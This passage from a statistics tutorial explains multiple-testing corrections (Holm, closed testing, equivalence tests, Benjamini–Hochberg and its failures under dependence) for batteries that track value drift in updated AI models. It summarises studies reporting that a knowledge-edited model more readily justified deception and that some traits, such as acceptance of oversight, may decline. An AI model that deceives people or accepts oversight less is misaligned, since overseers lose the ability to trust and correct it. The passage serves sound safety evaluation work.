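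The evaluator can choose any valid test for the sets, and the choice determines the method. Hommel (1988) notes that using Bonferroni for every set leads directly to Holm's method. To flag O1, for example, the evaluator has to reject all 524,288 sets that contain it. Bonferroni rejects a set of k traits if its smallest p-value is at most 0.05/k. Any set that also includes H1 or A1 is easily rejected. The hardest set to reject is O1 with the 17 traits that have larger p-values, where O1's p-value has to be at most 0.05/18. That is Holm's third threshold, so the evaluator can check it instead of testing every set.

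Hommel's method uses Simes's test for every set and flags at least as many traits as Hochberg's. Hochberg's is a simplified version that is easier to calculate by hand. In the battery, Hommel's method flags the same three traits.

### Counting real changes in a set chosen afterwards

An evaluator may notice several low p-values among the honesty traits and want to know how many of those changes are real. Choosing a set of traits because its results look interesting would normally invalidate a test, but Goeman and Solari (2011), in *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research*, showed that closed testing allows for this. For any set S, the evaluator finds the largest group of traits within S whose joint null hypothesis closed testing did not reject. If that group has k traits, then with 95% confidence at most k traits in S are unchanged, and at least |S| − k have changed.

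The confidence level applies to all the sets together. Every bound is correct unless the test wrongly rejects the one set that contains exactly the unchanged traits. The evaluator can therefore look at any number of sets and choose which to report.

Goeman and Solari illustrate this with p-values for 16 possible side effects of a drug, the lowest of which is 0.02. Neither FWER control nor false discovery rate control flags any of them. But a researcher might notice low p-values for diarrhea, for nausea and vomiting, and for stomatitis (a sore mouth), which all affect the digestive tract. Closed testing with Fisher's method gives 95% confidence that at least one of the three is real. It also shows that at least five of the ten effects with the lowest p-values are real, without identifying which ones. Both results assume that the side effects are independent, which Goeman and Solari concede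 is debatable.

For Simes's test, Goeman, Meijer and colleagues (2016), in *Simultaneous Control of All False Discovery Proportions in Large-Scale Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, found a formula that avoids testing every set. Let h be the size of the largest set that closed testing does not reject. The number of real changes in S is then at least the largest value of

1 − u + (number of traits in S with h × p ≤ u × α),

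where u runs from 1 to the number of traits in S. In the battery, h is 17, because Simes's test can't reject the set that remains after removing H1, A1 and O1. For the seven traits with p-values below 0.05, u = 1 gives the highest result, which is 3. This adds nothing to the three flags. Goeman and colleagues say that the test rarely yields extra information when there are few hypotheses but often does when there are many.

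Fisher's method, applied to the battery through closed testing, does better here and shows with 95% confidence that at least four of the seven traits changed. But it doesn't flag any individual trait. Even H1 isn't flagged, because the set of H1 and the ten traits with the highest p-values is not significant, as the ten weak results dilute the strong one. Fisher's method confirms only that at least one of H1, A1 and O1 changed, whereas Holm's method flags all three.

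The evaluator has to choose between the two before seeing the p-values. Fisher's method suits questions such as how widespread the drift is, if the traits are close to independent. Holm's method is better for deciding which traits to fix. There are other ways to count real changes, but *Only Closed Testing Procedures are Admissible for Controlling False Discovery Proportions* (2019) proves that any such method that isn't closed testing can be improved.

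### Showing that a trait stayed the same

None of these methods can show that a trait is stable. Holm notes that in significance tests generally, rejecting a null hypothesis is a "discovery" but accepting one is not, because the test does not limit the risk of missing a real effect. Goeman and Solari's bounds can likewise show that at least four traits changed, for example, but not that at least ten stayed the same.

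P2 in the battery, for example, shifted by 2.4 points with a p-value of 0.23, which is far too high for any method to flag. But its uncorrected 95% interval runs from −1.5 to 6.3 points, so the data are compatible both with no drift and with drift larger than the 6.0 points measured for O1.

An evaluator can support a claim of stability with an equivalence test, which swaps the null and alternative hypotheses. The evaluator first chooses a margin, the smallest change that would matter. The null hypothesis is that the trait drifted by at least that much, and rejecting it is evidence that any drift is smaller. The usual version runs two one-sided tests, one against a rise as large as the margin and one against a fall as large, and requires both to be significant. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin.

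Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, applied this to 15 alignment dimensions, including refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness, sycophancy, power-seeking and acceptance of correction. They trained four small Qwen and Llama models (1.7 to 8 billion parameters) further on mathematics or programming, then measured changes on each dimension. They used two training methods: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce worked solutions, and reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own solutions and earns a reward when a program confirms that they are correct.

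Four models and 15 dimensions make 60 results for each method, averaged over the two training subjects. With a margin of 5 percentage points, the researchers classed each result as shifted, equivalent to the original model, or indeterminate:

| | Shifted | Equivalent | Indeterminate | Average size of change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 18 | 32 | 10 | 4.96 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3 | 47 | 10 | 1.53 |

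After fine-tuning, the changes ranged from a 26-point fall to an 18.4-point rise, and about as many scores rose as fell. All three shifts under reinforcement learning occurred in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass safety training) better and endorsed fewer stereotypes, but hallucinated more.

Indeterminate results are easy to mistake for stable ones. After reinforcement learning, 57 of the 60 results showed no shift, but only 47 of those passed the equivalence test. The gap was wider in a second experiment, which broke the dimensions down into 112 finer results on two of the models and added a penalty during fine-tuning for departing from the original model's predictions. With the strongest penalty, 13 results shifted, 46 were equivalent and 53 were indeterminate.

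Some of the tests were too small to demonstrate equivalence in most circumstances. The two hallucination tests had 250 prompts each. If a model scores around 50% and the evaluator ignores the pairing of prompts, the standard error of the difference is about 4.5 points and the 90% interval extends about 7.4 points either way. That is wider than the 5-point margin, so even an observed change of zero would be indeterminate. With a very large test, a significance test can flag a change that is well inside the margin. On a bias test with 58,492 questions, for example, a one-point change would be at least 3.4 standard errors from zero.

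Averaging also hides some drift, because a dimension can pass as equivalent when changes within it cancel out. The finer-grained results from fine-tuning ranged from −67.6 to +42.6 points, with an average size of 8.76 points.

### Correcting equivalence tests

In an equivalence test, a false positive means declaring a trait stable when it has drifted by more than the margin. Correcting for many equivalence tests therefore makes it harder to claim stability, whereas correcting for many ordinary tests makes it harder to claim drift. An evaluator who mainly wants to avoid releasing a changed model should care more about the correction for equivalence tests.

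Elcock and colleagues report that they applied Holm's method "across metrics to control false positives", but they don't specify which results form a family. If a family is the 15 dimensions for one model and one training method, the strictest threshold is 0.05/15 = 0.0033. If it is all 60 results, the strictest threshold is 0.00083. They also don't make clear whether they counted the published results before or after the correction. If they counted them before, some of the 32 and 47 equivalent results would probably become indeterminate after it. They are clearer about a separate analysis, which compared changes in behavior with changes inside the models for seven concepts. All seven correlations were still significant after Holm's correction over those seven tests.

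The researchers also trained only one model for each combination of starting model, method and subject, so their intervals leave out the variation between training runs, which Liu and colleagues found can be substantial. The contrast between 18 shifts and three is unlikely to be due to random seeds alone, since it covers four models and two subjects. But retraining could well move individual results from one class to another.

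Correcting for multiple comparisons can make it hard to show that a trait is stable. With a standard error of 2 points and a margin of 5, a trait passes an uncorrected equivalence test if its shift is below about 1.7 points. Eight of the battery's 20 traits pass: A2, A3, A4, O4, F3, F4, P3 and P4. None passes after Holm's correction. P4 comes closest, with a shift of 0.2 points, but its equivalence p-value is 0.0082 and Holm's first threshold is 0.0025. Even a measured shift of zero would fail, with a p-value of 0.0062. If a tenth of the answers flip, the evaluator would need about 670 questions per trait instead of 250 to have an 80% chance of confirming that a truly unchanged trait is stable.

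An evaluator who approves an update only when every trait passes its equivalence test does not need a correction. If a trait has drifted beyond the margin, the update can be approved only if that trait wrongly passes its test, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. The correction matters when the evaluator wants to list which traits are stable.

### What strict control costs

The main objection to controlling the FWER is that it misses real drift. An uncorrected test has an 80% chance of catching a drift of 2.8 standard errors, or 5.6 points in the battery. Bonferroni's threshold lowers that chance to 41% with 20 traits, and would lower it to 25% with 100 traits and 10% with 1,000. Goeman and colleagues describe this as a general property of such methods, whose power to detect any one effect vanishes as the number of tests grows. Holm's method recovers only one more flag in the battery.

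Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, cited this loss of power as one reason to limit the share of flags that are false instead. The loss is particularly serious in safety testing. O2 has a p-value of 0.0124, and if that reflects a real decline in a model's acceptance of oversight, a strict correction has hidden the kind of change the battery is meant to find.

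False flags can also do harm. If any flag blocks a release, uncorrected tests on 20 independent traits would block 64% of the updates that changed nothing. Developers might then start to ignore even correct flags. With Holm's method, the tests would block at most 5% of the updates that changed nothing.

The reply is convincing only if a flag has that consequence by itself. Goeman and Solari distinguish confirmatory research, where the result is final and error control should be strict, from exploratory research, where later experiments will eliminate the false positives. A value battery can serve either purpose. If a flag only prompts the evaluator to write more questions about the trait, a false flag does little harm, and missing O2 is the worse mistake.

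An evaluator can also combine the two approaches. In the battery, the evaluator would retest on new questions the seven traits that had p-values below 0.05, then apply Holm's method to the new results alone. The first threshold would be 0.05/7, or 0.0071, instead of 0.0025, because the second family has only seven tests. Alternatively, the evaluator can test all 20 traits at Bonferroni's threshold and ask more questions. Raising the number per trait from 250 to about 475 would restore the 80% chance of catching a 5.6-point drift.

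## Controlling the share of flags that are false

An evaluator who can't ask more questions can still catch more drift by accepting a few false flags, as long as most flags are right. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) gave a simple procedure that limits the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of flags that are false, instead of the chance of any false flag. FDR control was the first alternative to familywise control to gain wide acceptance, especially in genetics, where older corrections often left few significant results among thousands of genes.

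### From one study to an average

The FDR is the average false discovery proportion (FDP) over hypothetical repetitions of a study, with the same update and test battery but different noise. Suppose that in 90 of 100 repetitions every flag is correct, and in the other ten half the flags are false. The FDR is then 5%, but an evaluator who ran one of those ten would report a list that is half wrong.

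If the update changed nothing, every flag is false. The FDP is then 1 in a study with at least one flag and 0 in a study with none, so its average, the FDR, is the probability of at least one flag, which is also the familywise error rate (FWER). A procedure that controls the FDR at 5% therefore flags something in at most 5% of updates that changed nothing, as Holm's method does.

When some traits have changed, the FDR can fall below the FWER, because correct flags reduce the share of flags that are false. The FDR never exceeds the FWER, so Holm's method controls both, but it is stricter than necessary if an evaluator only needs to control the FDR.

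### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

The Benjamini–Hochberg (BH) procedure starts from the p-values of all m traits and a chosen FDR level q, often 0.05. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the ith smallest with i × q/m. The evaluator then finds the largest i whose p-value is at or below its threshold, and flags that trait and every trait with a smaller p-value. With 20 traits and q = 0.05, the thresholds rise in steps of 0.0025:

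| i | Trait | p-value | Threshold | At or below it? | Adjusted p-value | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H1 | 0.00047 | 0.0025 | yes | 0.009 | yes |
| 2 | A1 | 0.0019 | 0.0050 | yes | 0.018 | yes |
| 3 | O1 | 0.0027 | 0.0075 | yes | 0.018 | yes |
| 4 | H2 | 0.0108 | 0.0100 | no | 0.0496 | yes |
| 5 | O2 | 0.0124 | 0.0125 | yes | 0.0496 | yes |
| 6 | H3 | 0.0278 | 0.0150 | no | 0.093 | no |
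| 7 | F1 | 0.0455 | 0.0175 | no | 0.130 | no |
| 8 | P1 | 0.1096 | 0.0200 | no | 0.274 | no |

The other 12 p-values are above their thresholds, so the evaluator flags five traits, two more than with Holm's method. H2's p-value is above its own threshold, but the evaluator still flags H2 because O2's p-value is below its threshold. This is reasonable, since the evidence of drift is slightly stronger for H2 than for O2.

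The thresholds come from a rough estimate of how many flags are false. If the evaluator flags every trait with a p-value of at most t, unchanged traits will produce at most m × t false flags on average. At t = 0.0125, that is 20 × 0.0125 = 0.25 false flags. The battery has five p-values that low, so the estimated false share is 0.25/5, or 5%. Raising t to F1's p-value of 0.0455 would give seven flags but increase the estimated false share to 0.91/7, or 13%. BH uses the largest t for which this estimated share is at most q.

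The same estimate gives the adjusted p-values in the table. For the trait with the ith smallest p-value, the adjusted p-value is the smallest value of m × p₍ⱼ₎/j for j from i to m. H2 and O2 share the value 0.0496 because the smallest value for both comes from O2's p-value.

Two of the five flags, O2 and H2, are therefore fragile. If the evaluator had measured O2's shift as 4.9 points instead of 5.0, its p-value would have been 0.0143, and both flags would have been lost even though H2's own result was the same. Adding one unchanged trait to the battery would usually have the same effect, because O2's adjusted p-value would rise to 0.052.

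In return, BH misses less drift than familywise control. With five flags, its threshold is 0.0125, which gives a 62% chance of catching a drift of 5.6 points, compared with 41% for Bonferroni. The evaluator can also choose a level other than 5%. If flags only determine which traits to retest, a q of 0.10 may be acceptable, and it would add H3 to the list.

### Why the procedure controls the average

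The FDR is the average of V/R, where V is the number of false flags and R is the number of all flags. Each false flag adds 1/R to this fraction, so the proof for independent traits only requires working out how much each unchanged trait adds on average.

Suppose one unchanged trait's p-value were replaced with zero, and BH then raised r flags. This number depends only on the other traits' p-values. Restoring the real p-value can't increase the number of flags, so the threshold can't rise above rq/m. If the real p-value is at or below rq/m, there are still r p-values at or below rq/m, so BH flags the trait and the total is still r. If it is above rq/m, BH can't flag the trait.

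So the trait adds 1/r if its p-value is at most rq/m, and nothing otherwise. A valid p-value for an unchanged trait falls at or below rq/m with a probability of at most rq/m, and independence means that this holds whatever the other traits' results. The average contribution is therefore at most

rq/m × 1/r = q/m.

The r cancels out, which is why the thresholds rise in equal steps. Adding up the contributions of the m₀ unchanged traits gives

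FDR ≤ q × m₀/m.

If 15 of the 20 traits are unchanged, the FDR is at most 0.05 × 15/20 = 3.75%. The bound doesn't depend on how far the other five drifted. The argument fails if the traits share noise, although BH still controls the FDR under some forms of positive dependence.

### Estimating how many traits stayed the same

The factor m₀/m makes BH stricter than necessary whenever some traits have changed. In 2002, the statistician John Storey proposed estimating this factor from the p-values and loosening the thresholds to match.

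The p-values of unchanged traits spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about half of them should be above 0.5. Traits that really drifted rarely have p-values that high. In the battery, six p-values are above 0.5, which suggests about 12 unchanged traits, or 60%. A slightly more cautious version adds one to the count, and with independent traits it provably keeps the FDR at or below q. The formula, with a cut-off λ, is

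estimated unchanged share = (1 + number of p-values above λ) / (m × (1 − λ)).

With λ = 0.5, this gives 7/10, or 0.7. The evaluator then divides each BH threshold by 0.7, which raises the fifth from 0.0125 to 0.0179 and the sixth from 0.0150 to 0.0214. H3's p-value of 0.0278 is still too high, so the evaluator flags the same five traits. But H2 and O2 are no longer borderline, because their adjusted p-values fall from 0.0496 to 0.035.

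The estimate is rough with only 20 traits. If 14 independent traits are unchanged, the number of them with p-values above 0.5 has a standard deviation of 1.9. Doubling that number to estimate the total also doubles the standard deviation, to 3.7 traits. The estimate also depends on the cut-off λ. For the same battery, a λ of 0.9 puts the estimated share of unchanged traits at 1.0, which leaves the BH thresholds as they were, so an evaluator should choose λ before seeing the results. The method helps most when an update has changed a large part of a long battery, and hardly at all when few traits have moved.

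### What the 5% applies to

An FDR of 5% doesn't mean that 5% of the flags in a given set are false. With five flags, for example, the false share has to be a multiple of 20%.

Suppose five of the 20 traits drifted so far that any test would catch them, and the other 15 are unchanged and independent. The FDR is exactly 3.75%, but BH raises at least one false flag in about 20% of such studies. In those studies, an average of 18% of the flags are false.

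The 5% doesn't apply to a selection of the flags either. If the five large changes were the purpose of the update, the evaluator might report only the unexpected flags, all of which would be false in this example.

The chance that a particular flag is false depends on its z, and can be well above or below 5%. Suppose 14 traits were unchanged and the other six had each drifted by 5.6 points. About 18% of traits with a z of 2.5, like O2's, would then be unchanged, compared with about 1% of traits with a z of 3.5, like H1's. The strong flags bring down the average, so a flag that only just passes is much less reliable than the FDR suggests.

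In a study of model preferences, *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) built 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of one statement, ordered from the least to the most desirable outcome. They had models choose between each version and 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair. For each ladder, they tested whether a version's position helped to predict held-out choices. They applied BH at 5% across the ladders, separately for each of 16 model configurations. Between 85% and 99% of the ladders passed in each configuration.

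The main text says that among the ladders called significant, "we expect at most 5% to be false discoveries on average", which is correct if the average is over repeated studies. An appendix wrongly extends this to a given number of significant ladders, claiming that if a study declares k significant, BH guarantees that no more than 0.05 × k of them, rounded up, are expected to be false. If none of the ladders had any effect and BH still flagged two, both would be false, but the appendix's formula gives a maximum of one. The appendix also presents BH as a remedy for an inflated familywise error rate. BH controls that rate only if there are no real effects, and it was 20% in the example with five large changes.

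The mistakes barely affect this study's results because nearly every ladder passed. With 85 of 100 passing, the BH threshold is 0.0425, so the correction changes little.

The design could fail badly in a drift study, though. Ajayi and colleagues calculated each p-value from 200 random reshufflings, so the lowest possible value was 1/201, or 0.00498. BH's first threshold for 100 tests is 0.0005, and the thresholds don't reach 0.00498 until the tenth. If an update changed only nine of 100 independent traits, this method could flag them only if at least one unchanged trait also happened to reach the minimum p-value. About 64% of the time, none would, and the method would miss all nine changed traits, however far they had drifted. About 2,000 reshufflings would solve the problem.

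### Why flagged shifts look too large

Evaluators usually report how far each flagged trait moved, and these figures tend to be too high. Evaluators flag a trait only if its measured shift is large, which is more likely when noise exaggerates the shift.

Suppose a trait drifted by 4 points and the battery's standard error is 2. Over many studies, the measured shift averages 4 points. But at a p-value threshold of 0.0125, the evaluator flags the trait only if the measured shift is at least about 5 points, which happens 31% of the time. In those studies the measured shift averages 6.3 points, more than 50% above the true shift. The overestimate is smaller for large shifts, because they would pass the threshold even without noise. When a true drift of 7 points is flagged, the measured shift averages 7.6.

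Ordinary confidence intervals fail for the same reason. A 95% interval contains the true value 95% of the time if the evaluator reports intervals for every trait, but not if they report only those for flagged traits. If a flagged trait has not changed, its interval always misses the true value of zero, because a p-value below 0.05 means the 95% interval excludes zero.

In 2005, Yoav Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli proposed intervals that allow for this selection. They control the false coverage rate, which is the average share of reported intervals that miss the true value. If the evaluator selects R of m traits, each interval gets a confidence level of 1 − qR/m. Five flags among 20 traits give 1 − 0.05 × 5/20, or 98.75%, which means going 2.5 standard errors either side of the measured shift instead of 1.96:

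| Trait | Measured shift (points) | Ordinary 95% interval | Selection-adjusted interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 7.0 | 3.1 to 10.9 | 2.0 to 12.0 |
| A1 | 6.2 | 2.3 to 10.1 | 1.2 to 11.2 |
| O1 | 6.0 | 2.1 to 9.9 | 1.0 to 11.0 |
| H2 | 5.1 | 1.2 to 9.0 | 0.1 to 10.1 |
| O2 | 5.0 | 1.1 to 8.9 | 0.0 to 10.0 |

O2's interval starts just above zero. The adjusted intervals always agree with BH in this way, because BH's p-value threshold for R flags is also qR/m. Using them avoids the mismatch between Holm's flags and Bonferroni's intervals.

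The adjustment widens the intervals but leaves them centered on the measured shifts, which are still too high on average. To find out how far O2 moved, the evaluator can measure the flagged traits again with new questions and report only the new figures. These aren't biased upwards, because their noise didn't affect which traits were flagged.

### Testing differences that a language model proposes

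New data can also validate a hypothesis the evaluator didn't have in advance. A fixed battery can find drift only in the traits it includes. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) instead had a language model suggest what had changed, then tested its suggestions.

They compared each modified model with its original on three sets of prompts:

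- Persona has 135 categories of behavior and attitudes, such as narcissism or the desire to avoid human monitoring, with 1,000 statements in each. The researchers asked the models whether they would say each statement.
- BOLD has 23,679 openings of Wikipedia sentences about people, professions, religions and politics for the models to complete. The researchers sorted these into 50 groups by meaning.
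- TruthfulQA has 817 questions about common misconceptions, which they sorted into 15 groups.

For each category or group, GPT-5 read 20 responses from each model and wrote a short description of how the two differed. These descriptions were the hypotheses, 200 for each modified model.

A second language model, Qwen3-Next, then judged responses to prompts that GPT-5 had not seen. Given a hypothesis and a response, but not told which model wrote the response, it rated from 0 to 100 how well the response matched the description of the original model. The researchers used a one-sided Mann–Whitney test to check whether the original model's responses tended to get higher ratings. They applied BH at 5% to the hypotheses from each set of prompts separately.

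The new prompts are essential because GPT-5 can nearly always find some difference between two sets of 20 responses. Testing its description on the same responses would mostly confirm differences that arose by chance.

The researchers studied three modifications of small Llama models. Reasoning distillation trained a model on worked reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a larger model. Knowledge editing changed ten facts directly in a model's weights. Unlearning trained a model to forget Harry Potter. The table gives the number of hypotheses that passed, averaged over three runs:

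| Modification | Persona (of 135) | BOLD (of 50) | TruthfulQA (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Knowledge editing | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning | 0 | 10.0 | 0.67 |

The distilled model kept to the question more than the original did, described itself as an AI without goals of its own, and was more supportive of human oversight. The model changed by knowledge editing often turned questions into psychological assessments, strayed into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and more readily justified deception. One of its ten edits had made Tirana, the Albanian capital, the answer to an unrelated question.

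A standard test would have missed most of this. The edited model's probabilities of answering yes or no to the Persona statements moved by an average of only 0.015.

The count of 41 for knowledge editing had a standard deviation of 12 across the three runs, compared with 2.5 for distillation. Many of the edited model's differences were small and close to the threshold. BH magnifies the resulting instability because each extra hypothesis that passes raises the p-value threshold for the rest. With 41 of 135 passing, the threshold is 0.015, compared with 0.00037 if only one passed.

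Pope and colleagues say that their method does not report differences when there are none, and cite the unlearned model's result on Persona. None of 135 hypotheses passed in any of the three runs, although each had 400 ratings, compared with 120 for distillation. That is encouraging, but the unlearned model had changed, so this isn't a test of two identical models. On TruthfulQA, the average of 0.67 and its spread are consistent with two hypotheses passing in one run and none in the others. If there were no real differences, the chance of a false flag in at least one of three runs would be up to 14%, so these two could be false or correct. Comparing the original model with itself, as in Kaplan's null test, would have been a better check.

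A hypothesis can also pass without being an accurate description. The test shows only that the judge could use it to tell the models apart, and GPT-5's descriptions often combined several differences when one might have been enough. Under narcissism, the distilled model's agreement with the statements rose by only 0.04, but the hypothesis separated the models very well because the distilled model had started to analyze each statement step by step. Recording this as drift in narcissism would be wrong, even though the flag correctly indicates that the models differ.

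The results also depend on the judge. Averaged over the three sets of prompts, 29.3 hypotheses about knowledge editing passed with Qwen3-Next, compared with 14.0 with a small Gemini model and 16.7 with GPT-5-nano. The modifications ranked in the same order under all three judges, with distillation first and unlearning last.

### Many flags from one change

Pope and colleagues tested whether their method could recover a known change by comparing a Gemini model with the same model given an added instruction to answer as a particular kind of person, such as someone interested in music or a believer in Hinduism. They did this for 36 personas, four times each, and tested each one on the 35 prompt categories about other subjects.

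On average, 34.6 of the 35 hypotheses passed. In every run, another language model judged that at least one of them identified the persona, and on average it judged that 65% did. Its verdicts agreed with those of two human raters about as often as the raters agreed with each other.

These flags are correct, since the model's answers did differ in nearly every category, but they all come from a one-sentence instruction. The 108 flags for the distilled model could likewise reflect a few broad changes, such as its habit of reasoning step by step, that show up under many headings. The count also depends on how GPT-5 looks for differences. The researchers normally told it to avoid themes it had already covered. In a version of the experiment with a different judge, dropping this instruction raised the number of validated hypotheses about knowledge editing from 9 to 18.

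FDR control is less useful when many flags come from the same change. Suppose one change produces 35 correct flags in a battery of 36 traits, and the remaining trait is unchanged. BH will flag that trait if its p-value is at most 36 × 0.05/36, or 0.05, the same threshold as with no correction. If it does, the FDP is only 1/36, or about 3%. But a reader would see the 35 correct flags as one finding and the false flag as another, so one of the two findings would be false.

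To reduce the repetition, Pope and colleagues group hypotheses that lead the judge to similar ratings and pick one from each group. They also have GPT-5 summarize all the validated hypotheses as a list of themes. The themes are much easier to read and are what most readers will remember, but BH controls the error rate only for the hypotheses. The researchers suggest testing the themes in the same way in future work. Until then, a theme such as the edited model's greater willingness to deceive is GPT-5's interpretation of the evidence, with no known error rate.

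## What changes when traits move together

The proof that the Benjamini–Hochberg (BH) procedure controls the false discovery rate (FDR) assumed independent traits, a condition few test batteries meet. Correlated noise can make a correction stricter than necessary. It also makes false flags cluster, so most studies have none and a few have many.

### Where the correlation comes from

Traits often share questions. If an answer counts towards both honesty and acceptance of oversight, an unlucky answer lowers both scores. *ATHOS* (2026), which presents a method for testing effects in overlapping subgroups of an experiment, gives the correlation between two subgroups' results as the number of shared members divided by the square root of the product of the two group sizes. By the same formula, the scores for two traits with 250 questions each, 100 of them shared, would have a correlation of 0.4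 if every shared answer got the same score on both traits.

Sharing a judge has a similar effect. If one automated judge reads each answer once and grades it on ten traits, a single misreading can distort all ten grades.

Correlated noise, which appears even when an evaluator compares a model with itself, affects error rates, while correlated real change mainly affects how the flags should be interpreted. If training makes a model more eager to please, its honesty, sycophancy and fairness scores may all shift, and the flags would reflect one change, as with the personas that Pope and colleagues tested. Traits with overlapping definitions are especially prone to this, even if they share no questions.

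An evaluator can estimate how noise is correlated across traits by running the old version many times and comparing the runs in pairs, since any shift between them is noise. With 20 such pairs, an estimated correlation has a standard error of about 0.2. A single update gives only one shift per trait, which is too little data to show how real changes are correlated.

Most published measurements cover trait scores rather than shifts in those scores. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave personality questionnaires to six small open models before and after post-training. After post-training, self-regulation rose with openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, and fell with neuroticism. Before post-training, only conscientiousness and agreeableness were clearly linked to self-regulation.

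The traits still overlapped only moderately. In one of the study's analyses, every trait had a variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), below 2, which means the other traits predicted less than half of its variation (R²). But these figures combine differences between models and prompts with random noise, so they can't be used as the noise correlation in a drift study. They also come from self-reports, which predicted behavior poorly. Only about 24% of the links between traits and behavioral tasks were statistically significant.

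### Twenty copies of one trait

To see how correlation affects each correction, consider the extreme case where 20 unchanged traits are really one trait under different names, so they always have the same p-value.

If all 20 traits move identically, their tests share one p-value. Bonferroni flags them only if that p-value is at most 0.0025, so its familywise error rate (FWER) falls from 4.9% with independent tests to 0.25%. Holm has the same FWER because its first threshold is the same. Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann (2011) give a more general version in *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence*. If m tests form B blocks of identical tests, Bonferroni controls the FWER at about αB/m instead of α. With α = 0.05, five domains of four identical traits each would give 1.25%.

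BH adapts better. When all 20 p-values are equal, the largest only has to pass the last threshold, 0.05, so BH flags every trait if the shared p-value is at most 0.05 and none otherwise. If no trait has drifted, the FDR is exactly the intended 5%, but in one study in twenty BH falsely flags all 20 traits. A reader would probably take 20 flags out of 20 as overwhelming evidence of drift, although they amount to a single test with a p-value of at most 0.05.

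### When BH still controls the average

In 2001, Yoav Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli proved that BH controls the FDR under positive regression dependence on a subset (PRDS), where the subset is the unchanged traits. Roughly, a higher p-value on an unchanged trait must not make high p-values on the other traits less likely.

The formal version uses increasing sets. A set D of possible results is increasing if raising any of the p-values in a result that belongs to D never takes it out of D. "At least 15 of the p-values are above 0.1" is an example. PRDS requires that for every unchanged trait i and every increasing set D,

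P(p ∈ D | pᵢ ≤ t) never decreases as t rises,

where p is the full list of p-values. Benjamini and Yekutieli's original definition conditioned on pᵢ = t, which is stricter, but *False discovery rate control with compound p-values* (2025) notes that the version with pᵢ ≤ t is enough. Under PRDS, the FDR is at most q × m₀/m, the same limit as for independent traits.

Positive dependence helps limit the share of flags that are false. In a study with R flags, each false flag adds 1/R to that share. If noise that lowers one unchanged trait's p-value tends to lower the other p-values too, false flags occur mostly in studies where R is large, so each adds less to the share.

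One-sided tests with normally distributed noise satisfy PRDS if no unchanged trait is negatively correlated with any other trait. But drift tests are usually two-sided, and a low two-sided p-value can come from noise in either direction. Suppose honesty is unchanged, acceptance of oversight has fallen, and the noise in their scores is positively correlated. If noise pushed the honesty score down, it probably also exaggerated the fall in acceptance, which lowers the p-value for oversight. If noise pushed the honesty score up by the same amount, the p-value for honesty is equally low, but the noise probably hid part of the fall in acceptance. A low p-value for honesty therefore doesn't consistently predict a lower or higher p-value for oversight.

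### A conjecture that failed in 2026

For about twenty years, statisticians widely believed that BH controls the FDR for two-sided normal tests whatever the correlations, because it did so in many simulations. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) disproved this. GPT-5.6 Pro, an OpenAI model, produced the counterexample and the proof in about 90 minutes, and Dobriban checked them.

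In the counterexample, 96% of the hypotheses are true nulls, which correspond to unchanged traits. A shared source of noise pushes their scores one way and the scores of the changed traits the other way. When this noise is strongly negative, it makes the real changes look larger, so BH flags more traits and loosens its threshold. The same noise pushes the scores of the unchanged traits away from zero, so more of them pass the looser threshold. With q = 0.01 and many tests, the FDR is above 0.0104.

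That excess is tiny, but *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* (Lei, 2026) gives worse cases. At q = 0.05, the FDR can reach at least 0.063 with two-sided tests and at least 0.081 with one-sided tests. As q gets smaller, the ratio of the true FDR to q grows without limit. All the correlations in the two-sided construction are positive, so checking that traits tend to rise and fall together isn't enough to guarantee that the FDR stays at or below q.

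Both results may hold only with far more than 20 tests. For small batteries, *On the false discovery rate of one-sided p-values under Gaussian dependence* (Lyu and Wang, 2026) is more reassuring, though incomplete. One result covers traits whose noise is either identical or exactly opposite. With one-sided tests on such traits, the FDR never exceeds q with up to seven traits, can reach 1.05q with eight, and stays below 1.135q for any number. The paper also shows that if nothing changed and no correlation is positive, BH at 5% raises a false flag at most 5.147% of the time.

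The corresponding question for two-sided tests is still open. If nothing changed, BH flags something exactly when Simes's test rejects the null hypothesis for the whole battery, and nobody has proved that Simes's test keeps to its level under every correlation. *Exact Simes inequalities for two-sided Gaussian tests* (Zhang, 2026) proves it for three tests at the 5% level, and for any fixed number of tests at a sufficiently small level, but gives no value for that level. Hochberg's and Hommel's methods also depend on Simes's test, so they have the same gap.

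### A correction for any kind of dependence

Benjamini and Yekutieli also showed how far BH can go wrong. Under any dependence at all, its FDR is at most q × m₀/m multiplied by

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m.

For 20 traits the sum is about 3.60, so BH at 5% has an FDR of at most 18%. Dividing q by this sum restores the 5% limit. In the invented battery, the thresholds then rise in steps of 0.000695 instead of 0.0025:

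| i | Trait | p-value | BH threshold | Benjamini–Yekutieli threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H1 | 0.00047 | 0.0025 | 0.00069 |
| 2 | A1 | 0.0019 | 0.0050 | 0.00139 |
| 3 | O1 | 0.0027 | 0.0075 | 0.00208 |
| 4 | H2 | 0.0108 | 0.0100 | 0.00278 |
| 5 | O2 | 0.0124 | 0.0125 | 0.00347 |

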